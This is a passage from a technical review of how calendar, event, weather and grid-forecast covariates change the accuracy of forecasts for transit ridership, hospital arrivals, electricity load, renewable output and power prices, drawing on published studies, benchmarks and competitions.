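Calendar data help most when the forecast is too far ahead for recent counts to be of much use. In *Forecasting of the Montreal Subway Smart Card Entry Logs with Event Data*, Toqué, Côme and colleagues (2020) predicted entries at 68 metro stations for every quarter-hour up to a year ahead. They trained on 2015 and 2016, tested on 2017, and added covariates in steps. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in passengers per quarter-hour, for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

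| Inputs | Error |
|---|---|
| Weekday and month | 50.4 |
| Plus holidays, school and university vacations, and a station renovation | 41.4 |
| Plus times and places of planned events | 39.7 |
| Plus type of event | 38.5 |

Holiday and vacation data lowered the error by 18%, and data on planned events lowered it by another 7%. At stations and on days with an event, the event data cut the error by 19%, from 153.3 to 124.7. A real forecast made a year ahead would probably gain somewhat less from event data, since organizers announce many concerts only a few months beforehand.

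Adding columns can also make a forecast less accurate. The event data increased the number of inputs from 24 to 91,896, with only two years of daily data for training. The random forest handled the extra inputs, but the error of a neural network given the same inputs rose from 43.8 to 63.6.

*RideBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on ride-hailing. Its data imitate the half-hourly records of the Chinese company DiDi for 200 areas over four years. The covariates are a weather score, three holiday columns (public holidays, traditional festivals and Western festivals) and two columns for large events. Lin and colleagues tested more than 30 methods on the last six months, after training those that needed it on the first three years. They measured the total absolute error as a percentage of the total count.

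For forecasts a week ahead, the best model with covariates, a neural network called TiDE, had an error of 12.8% in holiday periods. The best model without them had 14.9%, and the seasonal naive forecast had 19.8%. Over the whole test period, the errors of the two models were much closer, at 10.4% and 10.8%, because past demand already contains the daily and weekly pattern.

In Lin and colleagues' ablation of the covariate models, TiDE's error fell the most, by an average of 10.4% across periods affected by weather, holidays and large events. A dispatcher would gain less than that, because the benchmark treats the coming week's weather as known. Chronos-2 gained less from holidays than from weather. A likely reason is that the holiday column contains arbitrary codes, and a model without further training has to infer their meaning from four weeks of history, which may include no holidays.

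At eight weeks ahead, covariates no longer gave a clear advantage. A model without them had the lowest error, 12.6%, and the best covariate model had 12.9%, though TiDE was best at predicting the direction of day-to-day changes. The holiday dates were just as certain at this horizon, so uncertainty about them can't explain the result. The models may have been poor at using the dates over 2,688 half-hour steps.

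### Calendar and weather in hospital arrivals

Several studies of emergency departments allow a comparison of the calendar with weather, because they added one after the other. Erkamp and colleagues trained their regression on data from June 2016 to the end of 2018 and tested it on 2019. With no inputs, the average error was 12.2% of daily arrivals. Weekdays, seasons, holidays, vacations, carnival and a time trend lowered it to 8.72%, and adding weather lowered it only to 8.68%. They used measured rather than forecast weather, which should have made weather more useful, so it would probably add nothing to a real forecast.

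Crisafulli and colleagues predicted arrivals per shift at a hospital in Palma, on Mallorca, from the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists. They tested weather ex ante, using forecasts issued the day before. Adding the weather forecasts changed the error of their random forest from 9.0% to 9.2% for the morning shift, from 10.3% to 10.0% for the afternoon and from 12.1% to 11.7% for the night. None of these differences was statistically significant. *Evaluating a candidate predictor beyond statistical significance* cites another study, by Marcilio and colleagues, in which temperature did not improve forecasts that already used the calendar.

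Weather data helped far more in Boston than in the Netherlands or Palma, even allowing for the use of measured rather than forecast weather. Burlotos and colleagues started with a model that used weekdays, holidays, hours of daylight and average arrivals over the past 28 days. Adding rain, snow, wind and departures from normal temperature raised the share of variance explained from 40.4% to 47.3% on a randomly chosen fifth of the days, which corresponds to a mean squared error about 12% lower and a typical error about 6% lower. Boston has heavy snow, which keeps people at home, and Crisafulli and colleagues suspect that Mallorca's weather is so mild and regular that the date is already a good substitute for it.

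How much weather data improves a forecast also depends on whether people can put off the visit. *Forecasting Visitor Demand from Open AI-Camera Counts and Weather* (Khanzada, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily counts at three sites in Fukui, Japan, using only the weather forecasts available at the time. At the railway station, a model with weekdays, holidays, months and recent counts had an error of 14.4% three days ahead, and adding weather did not reduce it. At a summit park, adding weather lowered the error from 38.5% to 31.9%. Weather forecasts gave 94% of the improvement that perfect weather information would have given three days ahead, but only 23% six days ahead.

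### Few cases, local effects and shocks

Most holidays occur once a year, so even a long history contains few examples. In Erkamp and colleagues' calendar model, the standard error was 1.0 patients for the Friday effect and 4.3 for the carnival effect. In a more detailed version, a holiday on a Friday lowered arrivals by an estimated 27 patients, with a standard error of 9.9. That version's typical error for a single day was 9.7, so the estimate probably comes from one Friday.

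One remedy is to shrink uncertain effects towards zero. Prophet does this by assuming in advance that holiday effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν². If a holiday has occurred n times, with an average departure d from the normal pattern and day-to-day noise of variance σ², the estimated effect is roughly

d × nν² / (nν² + σ²)

When ν equals σ, the model uses half of the observed departure after one occurrence and three-quarters after three. This limits the influence of one unusual Easter, but it also makes the forecast understate the effect of a holiday when that effect is large. Others omit the effect, as *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue* (2021) did for retail revenue because two years of data were too few.

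Calendar covariates can make forecasts worse when the model is fitted to a short history. Crisafulli and colleagues also fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to the 365 days before each forecast. Adding the calendar and population figures raised its error for the morning shift from 7.8% to 12.0% a week ahead, and from 8.5% to 30.2% at 28 days ahead. The researchers blame overfitting. Rare holidays are probably only part of the explanation, because the covariates also included a day counter and a steadily growing population, which are almost impossible to tell apart within a single year.

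Using a holiday effect estimated elsewhere is risky, since the same kind of day can have opposite effects in different places. Holidays lower emergency arrivals in Boston and the Netherlands, but *Enhancing the forecast accuracy of the daily number of patients arrivals* reports that national holidays and religious observances raise them in Iran. At a coastal cliff in Fukui, the median holiday count was 2.35 times the weekday median. Lin and colleagues found that holidays raised ride-hailing demand in general but lowered it in some areas. They also found that demand changed before the official start of a holiday and rebounded as people returned, and a single holiday indicator misses both patterns.

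The list of holidays has to be local too. Carnival raises arrivals at the Dutch hospital by 11%, and Crisafulli and colleagues had to add some of Palma's local holidays by hand. Japan's Obon festival is not a statutory holiday, so it is missing from the software list that Khanzada and colleagues used. They note that a version for Saudi Arabia would need indicators for Ramadan and the two Eids.

The 2020 lockdowns broke the link between the calendar and what people did. A model that treats Easter 2020 as an ordinary Easter will learn the wrong effect, but dropping the pandemic years removes some of the few examples of each holiday. Crisafulli and colleagues excluded March 2020 to December 2021, and Burlotos and colleagues stopped at 2019, so their main results apply to normal times. When Crisafulli's team applied their pre-pandemic random forest to 2022 without retraining, its error rose considerably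 for every shift except the night shift. A planned closure is easier to model because the forecaster can add a column for it, as Toqué and colleagues did for the station renovation.

In RideBench, large events brought smaller gains than weather or holidays, because each area had few of them and they differed widely. Even when an event's date is known, there may be no earlier case to show the size of its effect. *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about forecasts, includes a Wikipedia page whose traffic rose sharply around the Brexit referendum of June 2016. The date had been public for months, but a model trained on that page's history had no comparable vote to learn from. A metro breakdown or an unexpected news story has no date to enter in advance, so a model can respond only after the counts have started to change.

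## Weather in forecasting electricity demand

Electricity demand, or load, follows the calendar as hospital arrivals do, but it responds much more strongly to weather.

Most buildings need neither heating nor cooling at around 18°C. Load rises below that temperature as heaters come on and above it as air conditioners start, so a plot of load against temperature is roughly U-shaped. Over a whole year the two effects can cancel out, so the linear correlation between temperature and load may be close to zero even where temperature strongly affects load.

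How steeply electricity demand rises in hot or cold weather depends on the equipment people own. Many French homes have electric heating, and the French grid operator RTE has estimated that each degree of extra cold on a winter evening adds about 2.4 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Where most homes have gas heating and air conditioning, demand rises more steeply with heat than with cold.

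Demand's response to temperature also varies by hour, day of the week and season. A temperature of 30°C adds more load at 3 p.m. on a working day, when offices are full, than at the same hour on a Sunday. Buildings store heat, which delays the response. Walls and floors that warm up during the afternoon keep air conditioners running in the evening, and buildings usually need more cooling on the third day of a heatwave than on the first.

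### A standard regression of load on temperature

Tao Hong, an American researcher on load forecasting, developed a regression that has become a common benchmark:

Loadₜ = β₀ + β₁Trendₜ + β₂Mₜ + β₃Wₜ + β₄Hₜ + β₅WₜHₜ + f(Tₜ)

f(Tₜ) = β₆Tₜ + β₇Tₜ² + β₈Tₜ³ + β₉TₜMₜ + β₁₀Tₜ²Mₜ + β₁₁Tₜ³Mₜ + β₁₂TₜHₜ + β₁₃Tₜ²Hₜ + β₁₄Tₜ³Hₜ

Here Tₜ is the temperature in hour t, and M, W and H are categorical variables for the month, the day of the week and the hour of the day, so each β next to one of them stands for a set of coefficients. The term WₜHₜ gives every hour of the week its own level. With only a squared temperature term, the two arms of the U would be mirror images, and the cubed term lets one be steeper. The products of temperature with month and hour let the curve differ between January and July and between 3 a.m. and 3 p.m.

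The model has 285 coefficients, few compared with the 26,280 hours in three years of data. It uses no past load, so it can forecast any hour for which the forecaster has a temperature, whether tomorrow or next year. However, it can't use yesterday's errors to improve its forecasts.

The equation also leaves out stored heat. Wang, Liu and Hong (2016), in *Electric load forecasting with recency effect*, added the temperatures of preceding hours and the averages of preceding days, such as

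T̄ₜ = (Tₜ₋₁ + Tₜ₋₂ + … + Tₜ₋₂₄) / 24

Each added temperature has its own cubic and products with month and hour, which adds 105 coefficients. On total load in data from the 2012 energy forecasting competition, the extended model's error was 18% to 21% lower than the benchmark error from Hong's model. Both models used the measured temperatures, so the gain comes from using the same weather record more fully.

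Humidity matters mainly in summer, because damp air makes people feel hotter and air conditioners use energy to remove the moisture. Forecasters often combine it with temperature in a heat index. *Relative Humidity for Load Forecasting Models* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports lower errors at a North Carolina utility from entering relative humidity separately and letting the regression estimate its effect.

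A utility's territory may contain dozens of weather stations, some of them far from most customers. In *Weather station selection for electric load forecasting*, Hong, Wang and White (2015) used load data to choose among them. They fitted a load regression with each station's temperature in turn and ranked the stations by the fit. They then averaged the temperatures from the best station, the best two, the best three and so on, and kept the number of stations that gave the lowest error on data held back for testing.

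### A day hotter than normal

Suppose that a city's load at 5 p.m. on a July weekday, in megawatts (MW), is

L(T) = 3,000 + 6(T − 18)² − 0.08(T − 18)³

This expands to a cubic in temperature, the same form as Hong's model when the month, weekday and hour are fixed. Load is 3,520 MW at the normal temperature of 28°C and 4,080 MW at 33°C, an increase of 560 MW, or 16%.

A univariate forecast made the day before would be close to 3,520 MW, because past load doesn't indicate that the next day will be hot. With a temperature forecast of 32°C, one degree too low, the model predicts 3,956 MW, only 124 MW below the actual load. If the weather then returns to normal, a forecast that repeats the hot day's load will be 560 MW too high. Stored heat would increase the univariate forecast's error on the hot day. If the preceding day was also 5 degrees hotter than normal, and each degree in the 24-hour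 average adds 20 MW, load reaches 4,180 MW.

The curve also affects how a forecaster should use an uncertain weather forecast. Load is 3,140 MW at 23°C, 3,520 MW at 28°C and 4,080 MW at 33°C. If 23°C and 33°C are equally likely, expected load is 3,610 MW, which is 90 MW more than the load at the average temperature. *Using weather ensemble predictions in electricity demand forecasting* (Taylor and Buizza, 2003) ran a demand model on each of 51 scenarios from a weather ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, and averaged the results. For one to ten days ahead, this was more accurate than using a single weather forecast.

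### From minutes to months ahead

A forecaster hardly needs weather data to predict electricity demand a few minutes ahead, because temperature changes slowly and recent load already includes the air conditioners that are running. In *An evaluation of methods for very short-term load forecasting using minute-by-minute British data* (2008), James Taylor compared univariate methods, which use only past load, with a method based on weather forecasts. Univariate methods were best at 10 to 30 minutes ahead. Beyond about an hour, the most accurate forecast combined the weather-based method with Taylor's adaptation of exponential smoothing, which includes a daily and a weekly cycle, both updated as new observations arrive.

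Weather forecasts help most from a day to several days ahead, when the weather may have changed since the last load reading but is still fairly predictable. In the added-noise experiment described earlier, giving Chronos-2 the exact temperatures for the next day lowered its error on a utility's load by 20%.

To forecast demand months ahead, planners use weather scenarios, usually the weather of past years, because nobody can forecast the temperature of a particular afternoon that far in advance. They run the load model on the temperatures of each of the last 30 years, for example, which gives 30 possible load curves for next summer. Shifting each year's weather by up to three days in either direction increases the number of curves to 210 and allows a heatwave that happened on a weekend to fall on a weekday. The spread of the curves shows how high the peak could be.

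The middle of these curves will be close to what a purely seasonal model predicts, so temperature improves the central forecast little at this horizon, but it still helps to estimate the trend. If an unusually mild winter lowered load last year, a univariate model may treat the dip as a lasting decline. A regression on measured temperatures can separate the effect of the weather from the trend.

### The energy forecasting competitions of 2012 to 2017

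Hong and colleagues organized the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions, whose load tracks gave many teams the same data.

| Year | Task | Weather history supplied | Weather for the period to be forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hourly load in 20 zones of a US utility, for eight missing weeks in the past and one future week | Temperatures from 11 stations | Actual temperatures for the missing weeks, none for the future week |
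| 2014 | Quantiles of a US utility's hourly load over the next month, in repeated rounds | Temperatures from 25 stations | None |
| 2017, qualifying match | Quantiles of hourly load in the zones of New England, in real time and weeks ahead | Temperature and dew point, with a second track open to any data | None, though teams in the open track could look for forecasts |

The 2012 competition combined two problems. For the missing weeks, teams had the actual temperatures and the load before and after the gap, which made the task much easier than real forecasting. For the future week, they had to estimate the temperatures themselves. The winning team, Charlton and Singleton, used a regression on temperature and calendar variables. They improved it in stages by combining several weather stations, removing outliers and treating public holidays separately. Other leading teams used boosted trees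 or smooth curves instead of the fixed cubic.

In 2014, teams had to account for weather they could not know in advance. The winning team, Tololo from the French utility EDF, first forecast temperature probabilistically and then fed the resulting scenarios into a load model. Jingrui Xie selected weather stations, ran regressions on temperature scenarios and added simulated residuals to account for the variation in load that temperature did not explain.

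The 2017 competition was the first in the series to require ex ante forecasts in real time. Since the target months began weeks after the deadlines, ordinary weather forecasts could cover little of the period. Leading teams focused mainly on data cleaning, quantile regression, boosted trees and forecast combination.

The rankings show which methods skilled teams preferred, but not how much temperature data improved the forecasts, because the organizers did not rerun the winning models without it. The methods are also dated, since all three competitions came before foundation models that accept covariates.

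### Tests with foundation models in 2026

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, compared foundation models with boosted trees and random forests on 54 energy series, including the total load of Germany, France and California. Most forecasts covered the next one to three days in 15-minute steps. For the period ahead, the models received only weather forecasts that would have been available at the time, taken from the latest run the European weather centre ECMWF had issued at least nine hours before the energy forecast.

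Obermeier and colleagues ran three foundation models with and without covariates. The table gives the median error in the load category, measured as root mean squared error divided by the average size of the load, so an error of 0.04 is about 4% of typical load.

| Model | No covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| TimesFM | 0.037 | 0.106 |

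The covariates lowered the error of Chronos-2 by 7% and raised the error of the other two models. Toto-2.0, which cannot take covariates, had the lowest error in the category, 0.036. The comparison does not isolate the effect of weather, because the covariates also included calendar features, and the industrial load series had only calendar features. For total load, the covariates lowered the median error of Chronos-2 from 0.0324 to 0.0294 in California but only from 0.0274 to 0.0272 in France.

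A gain this small is surprising for France, where electric heating is common. One likely reason is that the models had only 1 to 12 weeks of history from which to infer how load responds to temperature. When the weather is similar throughout a few weeks, that response is hard to separate from the daily cycle. TimesFM fits a linear regression to the covariates in the supplied history, and a regression with many weather columns can easily overfit a short history. Consistent with this explanation, its error with covariates at the shortest horizon across all 54 series was 0.645 with 672 steps of history and 0.453 with 8,000. The test period for each series was also short, about 47 days for 15-minute data, so it could not include both a winter and a summer.

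Poor weather forecasts do not explain the small gain. In a separate analysis, Obermeier and colleagues changed the source of the weather data. The table below shows the errors for Chronos-2. The last column covers heat demand in the district heating network of Flensburg, Germany.

| Weather in the history | Weather for the period ahead | German load | French load | Flensburg heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
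| Archived forecasts | Nearly ideal forecasts | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.110 |
| Archived forecasts | Forecasts available at the time | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| Reconstructed actual weather | Forecasts available at the time | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.124 |

Nearly ideal weather forecasts made almost no difference to the error in predicting electricity load, but they lowered the error for district heating by 14%. Heat demand is mostly a response to cold, while much of a country's electricity goes to lighting, machines and other uses that depend on the time of day.

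For load, replacing the archived forecasts in the history with actual weather helped more. This seems to contradict the earlier result that a model should learn from the same kind of forecasts it will later receive, but that rule matters most when the forecasts are poor. Temperature forecasts one to three days ahead are good enough that a more accurate record of past weather may help more than one that matches the model's later inputs.

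Meyer and colleagues found a much larger advantage for models with weather data, but they used actual temperatures instead of forecasts. They predicted hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria 24 hours ahead, following a guide by the software project skforecast that tested models on the last two months of 2014. The training collections of many foundation models include the 2014 data, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the test on 62 days at the end of 2024. The covariates were the temperature measured at a Melbourne station and an indicator for public holidays. The table gives the mean absolute error in megawatts for some of the models.

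| Model | Temperature and holidays | Three weeks of history | Eleven months of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 349 | 324 |
| t0-beta | Yes | 369 | 335 |
| TabICL | Yes | 463 | 394 |
| Moirai-2.0 | No | 457 | 433 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 477 | 454 |
| Seasonal naive (previous day) | No | 615 | 615 |

With eleven months of history, Chronos-2 had 25% lower error than Moirai-2.0, the best model without covariates. The two models differ in more than their use of covariates, so the gap may not be due to temperature alone. With three weeks of history, TabICL was slightly less accurate than Moirai-2.0 even though it had the temperatures. Early summer in Melbourne also suits a temperature covariate well, because hot days often end in an abrupt cool change that cannot be predicted from the previous day's load. The 25% reduction is best read as an upper estimate of the benefit of temperature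 data for a favourable place and season.

Ansari and colleagues ran Chronos-2 on one electricity load series, first without covariates, then with past air temperature, dew point and air pressure, and finally with the future values of all three as well. The error fell each time they added weather data. The future values were probably measurements rather than forecasts, as is usual in public load datasets.

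Past weather alone also lowered the error in that example. It can help because buildings keep some of yesterday's heat and today's weather is a fair guide to tomorrow's. Past readings also make the model less likely to carry forward an unusual load caused by last week's cold spell. A single example shows that these gains are possible but not how common they are.

### What weakens the relation

Rooftop solar panels change what load figures represent, because a grid operator usually measures consumption minus the panels' output. On a hot, sunny afternoon, air conditioning use rises while the panels reduce demand on the grid, and temperature alone can't separate the two effects. Grid demand on a cloudy day and a clear day, both at 30°C, may differ by far more than Hong's equation allows, and the difference grows every year as households install more panels.

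Victoria may be an example. The error of the seasonal naive forecast there rose from 331 MW in the 2014 test to 615 MW in the 2024 test, so demand had become much harder to predict from the previous day. The rapid growth of rooftop solar in the state over that decade is a plausible cause, although Meyer and colleagues did not test it and two short periods can differ for many reasons. A forecaster can add solar radiation and installed panel capacity as covariates, or predict solar output separately and subtract it from consumption.

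Temperature becomes more important as homes replace gas boilers with heat pumps, because electricity demand then rises more steeply in cold weather. The increase per degree may also grow as temperatures fall, because heat pumps are less efficient in colder air. A model fitted to earlier winters will still do better with temperature than without it, but it will underestimate demand in a cold spell, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

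The relation between weather and demand is also much weaker for a single home than for a region. The FETS collection includes the electricity use of heat pumps in two households near Zurich. Even with weather covariates, Chronos-2 had median errors of 0.93 and 0.79 on these households, compared with 0.13 on the heating network of Flensburg. Whether a family is at home and when its heat pump switches on affect its electricity use more than a few degrees of temperature do. Across thousands of homes, these differences average out and the shared response to the weather remains.

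Data centres run day and night, and their load depends mainly on how much computing they do. Cooling takes some extra power in hot weather, but their load responds less to temperature than that of homes and offices. A region with many new data centres therefore has a growing share of load that temperature does not explain. A large data centre can also raise demand abruptly when it connects to the grid, which a smooth trend will miss. If the grid operator knows the connection date and planned size, both can serve as known-future covariates.

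Changes in habits alter how electricity demand responds to temperature at each hour. When people began to work from home in 2020, weekday heating and cooling moved from offices to houses, and the morning peak came later in many places. A model fitted to earlier years then used the wrong temperature-demand curve for that hour, even when its temperature data were accurate. More efficient air conditioners and better insulation change the curve more gradually, by flattening it.

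The usual remedy is to refit the model often and give recent data more weight, but this leaves fewer extreme days to learn from. Obermeier and colleagues found that the accuracy of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 stopped improving at about 2,000 steps of history, or three weeks of 15-minute data. In the Victoria study, however, extending the history from three weeks to eleven months lowered Chronos-2's error by 7%. With three weeks of history, a model adapts quickly to new habits, but at the first heatwave of the summer that history contains no hot days to show how far load will rise.

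## Weather and grid forecasts in predicting wind power, solar power and electricity prices

Weather influences how much electricity people use, but it almost entirely determines how much wind farms and solar panels produce. To predict their output, forecasters rely on numerical weather prediction, in which a computer model calculates how the atmosphere will develop from its current state. The covariate is itself a forecast, so its errors carry over into the power forecast. The most useful covariates for predicting electricity prices are grid operators' forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, which in turn depend on weather forecasts.

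### Wind speed and the power curve

The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. When the speed doubles, each kilogram of air carries four times the energy and twice as many kilograms pass the rotor every second, so the power is eight times as large. A turbine's power curve, which relates its output to wind speed, follows this rule over only part of its range. A typical turbine starts generating at about 3 metres per second (m/s), reaches full output at about 12 m/s, stays there in stronger winds and shuts down at about 25 m/s to avoid damage.

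For a turbine with a full output of 3 megawatts (MW), the rising part of the curve is roughly

P(v) = 3 × (v/12)³

where v is the wind speed in m/s. The effect of a wrong speed forecast depends on where it falls on the curve.

| Forecast speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) | Forecast output (MW) | Actual output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| 14 | 15 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 24 | 26 | 3.00 | 0 |

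In the first row, the wind is 12.5% stronger than forecast and the output is 42% higher. For small errors on this part of the curve, the percentage error in power is about three times the percentage error in speed. An error of 1 m/s doesn't change the output at 14 m/s, but a slightly larger error near the shutdown speed means losing all of it.

The curve also biases a forecast based on a single best guess of the wind speed. If 6 and 10 m/s are equally likely, the expected output is 1.06 MW, more than the 0.89 MW at the average speed of 8 m/s. If 10 and 14 m/s are equally likely, the expected output is 2.37 MW, less than the 3 MW at the average of 12 m/s. Forecasters can avoid this bias by fitting a model to archived weather forecasts instead of using the manufacturer's curve. The fitted model also captures the effects of local hills and of turbines sheltering one another.

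### Sunlight and cloud

Half of the problem in solar forecasting is astronomy. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-specific expert fusion for photovoltaic power forecasting*, calculate the sun's height above the horizon, α, from

sin α = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos ω

where φ is the latitude, δ depends on the date and ω on the time of day. A forecaster can compute all of these years ahead, so the sun's position is a known-future covariate with no forecast error.

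The uncertain part is mainly cloud. Bacher, Madsen and Nielsen (2009), in *Online short-term solar power forecasting*, separate the two by writing solar output p as

p = p_cs × τ

Here p_cs is the output under a clear sky, and τ is the fraction of it that the panels deliver, which is close to 1 on a clear day. For 21 rooftop systems in a Danish village, p_cs was estimated as the 85th percentile of output at similar times of day and year.

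Suppose clear-sky output is 1,000 watts at 10 a.m. and 1,500 watts at noon, and the panels are producing 600 watts at 10 a.m. Then τ, the ratio of actual to clear-sky output, is 0.6, and if the cloud cover stays the same, output at noon will be 900 watts. Repeating the last reading would give 600 watts, because it ignores the sun's higher position at noon. A weather forecast can add information only about how τ will change. Bacher and colleagues found that predictions were most certain for clear or fully overcast skies and least certain for partly cloudy ones.

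### When weather models overtake recent output

A power reading from a few minutes ago reflects the actual wind or cloud at the site, and conditions rarely change much in a quarter of an hour. The American global weather model that Xu and colleagues used is coarser, with cells about 28 kilometres from north to south and cloud and sunshine averaged over three or six hours. Its forecasts also take hours to compute and distribute, so Xu and colleagues assumed a six-hour delay. But weather forecasts lose accuracy more slowly than power readings go out of date, so at some horizon the weather forecast becomes more useful.

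Bacher and colleagues located this crossover for solar power. They predicted τ from its own recent values, from weather forecasts, or from both. The model with both inputs, for a horizon of k hours, is

τₜ₊ₖ = m + a₁τₜ + a₂τₜ₋ₛ + b₁wₜ₊ₖ + eₜ₊ₖ

where τₜ is the latest value, τₜ₋ₛ is the latest available value from the same time of day as the target, wₜ₊ₖ is the weather forecast converted into a prediction of τ, and eₜ₊ₖ is the error. The table shows how far each model lowered the root mean squared error compared with a simple reference, which repeats the last reading for the first two hours and the same hour of the previous day after that.

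| Inputs | 1 to 6 hours ahead | 19 to 29 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Recent output | 27% | 17% |
| Weather forecasts | 25% | 36% |
| Both | 35% | 36% |

One hour ahead, recent power output alone gave better predictions than weather forecasts alone. From two to six hours ahead, weather forecasts were slightly better, and combining the two was clearly better than using either alone. For the next day, adding recent output to the weather forecasts lowered the error by only 1%. The data cover one village in 2006, with new weather forecasts twice a day. More frequent weather forecasts would probably become the better input at a shorter horizon.

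Satellite images can improve short-term solar forecasts by showing approaching clouds. *Prediction of Solar Radiation Based on Spatial and Temporal Embeddings* (2022) describes earlier work in which satellite cloud tracking was more accurate than a weather model up to five hours ahead.

Weather-model inputs can make solar forecasts less accurate at horizons under an hour. *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) compares published studies and associates these inputs with a skill score about 9 percentage points lower at those horizons. It associates the use of past output with a skill score 5.7 points higher within the hour and 8.2 points higher later in the same day. The studies also differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than Bacher and colleagues' test on a single dataset.

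In *Local wind speed forecasting at short time horizons*, Baggio, Pujol and colleagues (2025) predicted wind speed one to six hours ahead at 278 weather stations in south-eastern France. A linear regression on past measurements was more accurate than the French regional weather model AROME up to about three hours ahead, and AROME was more accurate beyond that. A neural network that combined station readings with two weather models beat both throughout. Its error was 2% lower than the regression's at one hour and 37% lower at six hours. Compared with AROME's, its error was 37% lower at one hour and 28% lower at six.

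The three-hour figure is probably too long for a well-run wind forecast. Baggio and colleagues had only AROME's midnight run, so a forecast made at 6 p.m. relied on a weather forecast that was 18 hours old. A neural network that corrected AROME's local errors had an error about 27% lower than raw AROME's. The full combination was only 28% better than raw AROME at six hours, so recent station readings seem to have added very little by then.

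The test also measured wind speed rather than power. *Fourier Geometric Wind Power Forecasting with Numerical Weather Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern for the power output of three wind farms, where weather data helped more over six hours than over three. However, the weather data come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather using later observations, so the size of the gain is an ex post result.

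### The competitions of 2014 and 2024

The wind and solar tracks of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition supplied weather forecasts, unlike the load track, which gave teams no weather data for the month they had to predict. Teams predicted quantiles of the next day's hourly output at ten wind farms and three solar plants in Australia. In *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025) credit the 2014 contest with making tree-based methods popular for wind and solar power. Those methods still perform well. In 2026, Xu and colleagues combined several models to forecast output at the same three solar plants, and the combination was only about as accurate as boosted trees alone.

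The 2024 competition was much closer to an energy trader's work. Every day from 19 February to 18 May, teams had until 9:20 a.m. to submit nine quantiles of the portfolio's output for each half-hour of the next day. The portfolio was the 1.2-gigawatt Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and about 2.4 gigawatts of solar panels in eastern England. The organizers supplied forecasts from a German and an American weather model, and teams could add any other data. Because the next day's weather had not happened yet, no team could use measurements of it by mistake.

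The winning team, SVK, trained separate boosted trees for wind and solar on each weather model, then combined the predictions. Adding a third weather model, from Norway, to the other two lowered its quantile loss by 8% in a test on 2023 data. This result does not measure how much weather data improve a forecast that has none. Two of the top five teams used only the weather data that the organizers supplied, so teams could do well without additional sources.

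Some of the most important information was unrelated to the weather. On 19 January a fault in Hornsea 1's export cable limited how much power the wind farm could deliver. Its owner published the limits in official notices, so the available capacity was in effect a known-future covariate. SVK capped its forecasts accordingly, while the organizers' benchmark ignored the fault and performed extremely poorly. On 23 March the wind farm stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative, and no team predicted it. The fourth-placed team also had to correct its solar forecasts for newly installed panels, according to *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (2025).

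Teams also sold the portfolio's output in a simulated market, so Browell and colleagues could estimate the value of accuracy. Among the better teams, a quantile loss lower by 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months. At that rate, a further 8% improvement would be worth roughly £320,000 to SVK. Bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than SVK made. Perfect bidding decisions would have earned £105.2 million, but would also have required knowing the prices.

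### How demand and renewable supply set the day-ahead price

Most European power exchanges hold an auction around noon for each hour of the following day. The exchange accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price for everyone. Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, so their offers are accepted first. The price therefore depends mainly on residual load, which is demand minus wind and solar output.

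Suppose demand is 55 gigawatts (GW) and, besides wind and solar, there are 20 GW of nuclear and lignite plants offering power at €20 per MWh, 20 GW of coal plants at €60 and 20 GW of gas plants at €100.

| Wind and solar output (GW) | Residual load (GW) | Last plants needed | Price (€ per MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | Gas | 100 |
| 20 | 35 | Coal | 60 |
| 30 | 25 | Coal | 60 |
| 40 | 15 | Nuclear and lignite | 20 |

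An extra 10 GW of wind can lower the price by €40/MWh or leave it unchanged, depending on which plants set the price. If wind and solar exceed demand, the price can fall below zero, because some producers would rather pay to keep running than shut down. Past prices show the usual daily pattern but not whether tomorrow will be windy.

Grid operators publish forecasts of the next day's load, wind and solar output. Forecasters can legitimately use these as known-future covariates, despite their errors, because the same numbers are available on the day of the forecast as in a later test. For predicting prices, they may be better covariates than the actual values, because bidders at noon don't know the next day's wind either and the price reflects the wind they expect. An error in the operator's forecast therefore harms a price forecast only where bidders expect something different, whereas an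 error in a temperature forecast directly harms a demand forecast.

Forecasters have to check when each series becomes available. European rules require grid operators to publish load forecasts at least two hours before the auction closes, but let them publish wind and solar forecasts as late as 6 p.m., after a noon auction has closed. A trader may therefore need a commercial wind or solar forecast from that morning instead.

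### Five electricity markets

Jesus Lago and colleagues released a public dataset in 2021 that has become a standard test of price forecasts. It contains six years of hourly prices from five markets, each with two day-ahead forecasts as covariates. Olivares, Challu and colleagues (2021) used it in *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* to test NBEATSx, a version of the neural network NBEATS that accepts covariates. They tested on the last two years of each series, which fall between 2015 and 2018, and retrained the models every day.

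The table gives mean absolute errors in the market's currency per MWh. The autoregression is a linear model that predicts each price from earlier prices. NBEATSx is the version its developers call generic.

| Market | Covariates (day-ahead forecasts) | Autoregression without → with | NBEATS → NBEATSx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Load, wind | 2.26 → 2.01 | 2.08 → 1.58 |
| PJM (eastern US) | Load in the system and in one zone | 3.83 → 3.53 | 3.49 → 2.91 |
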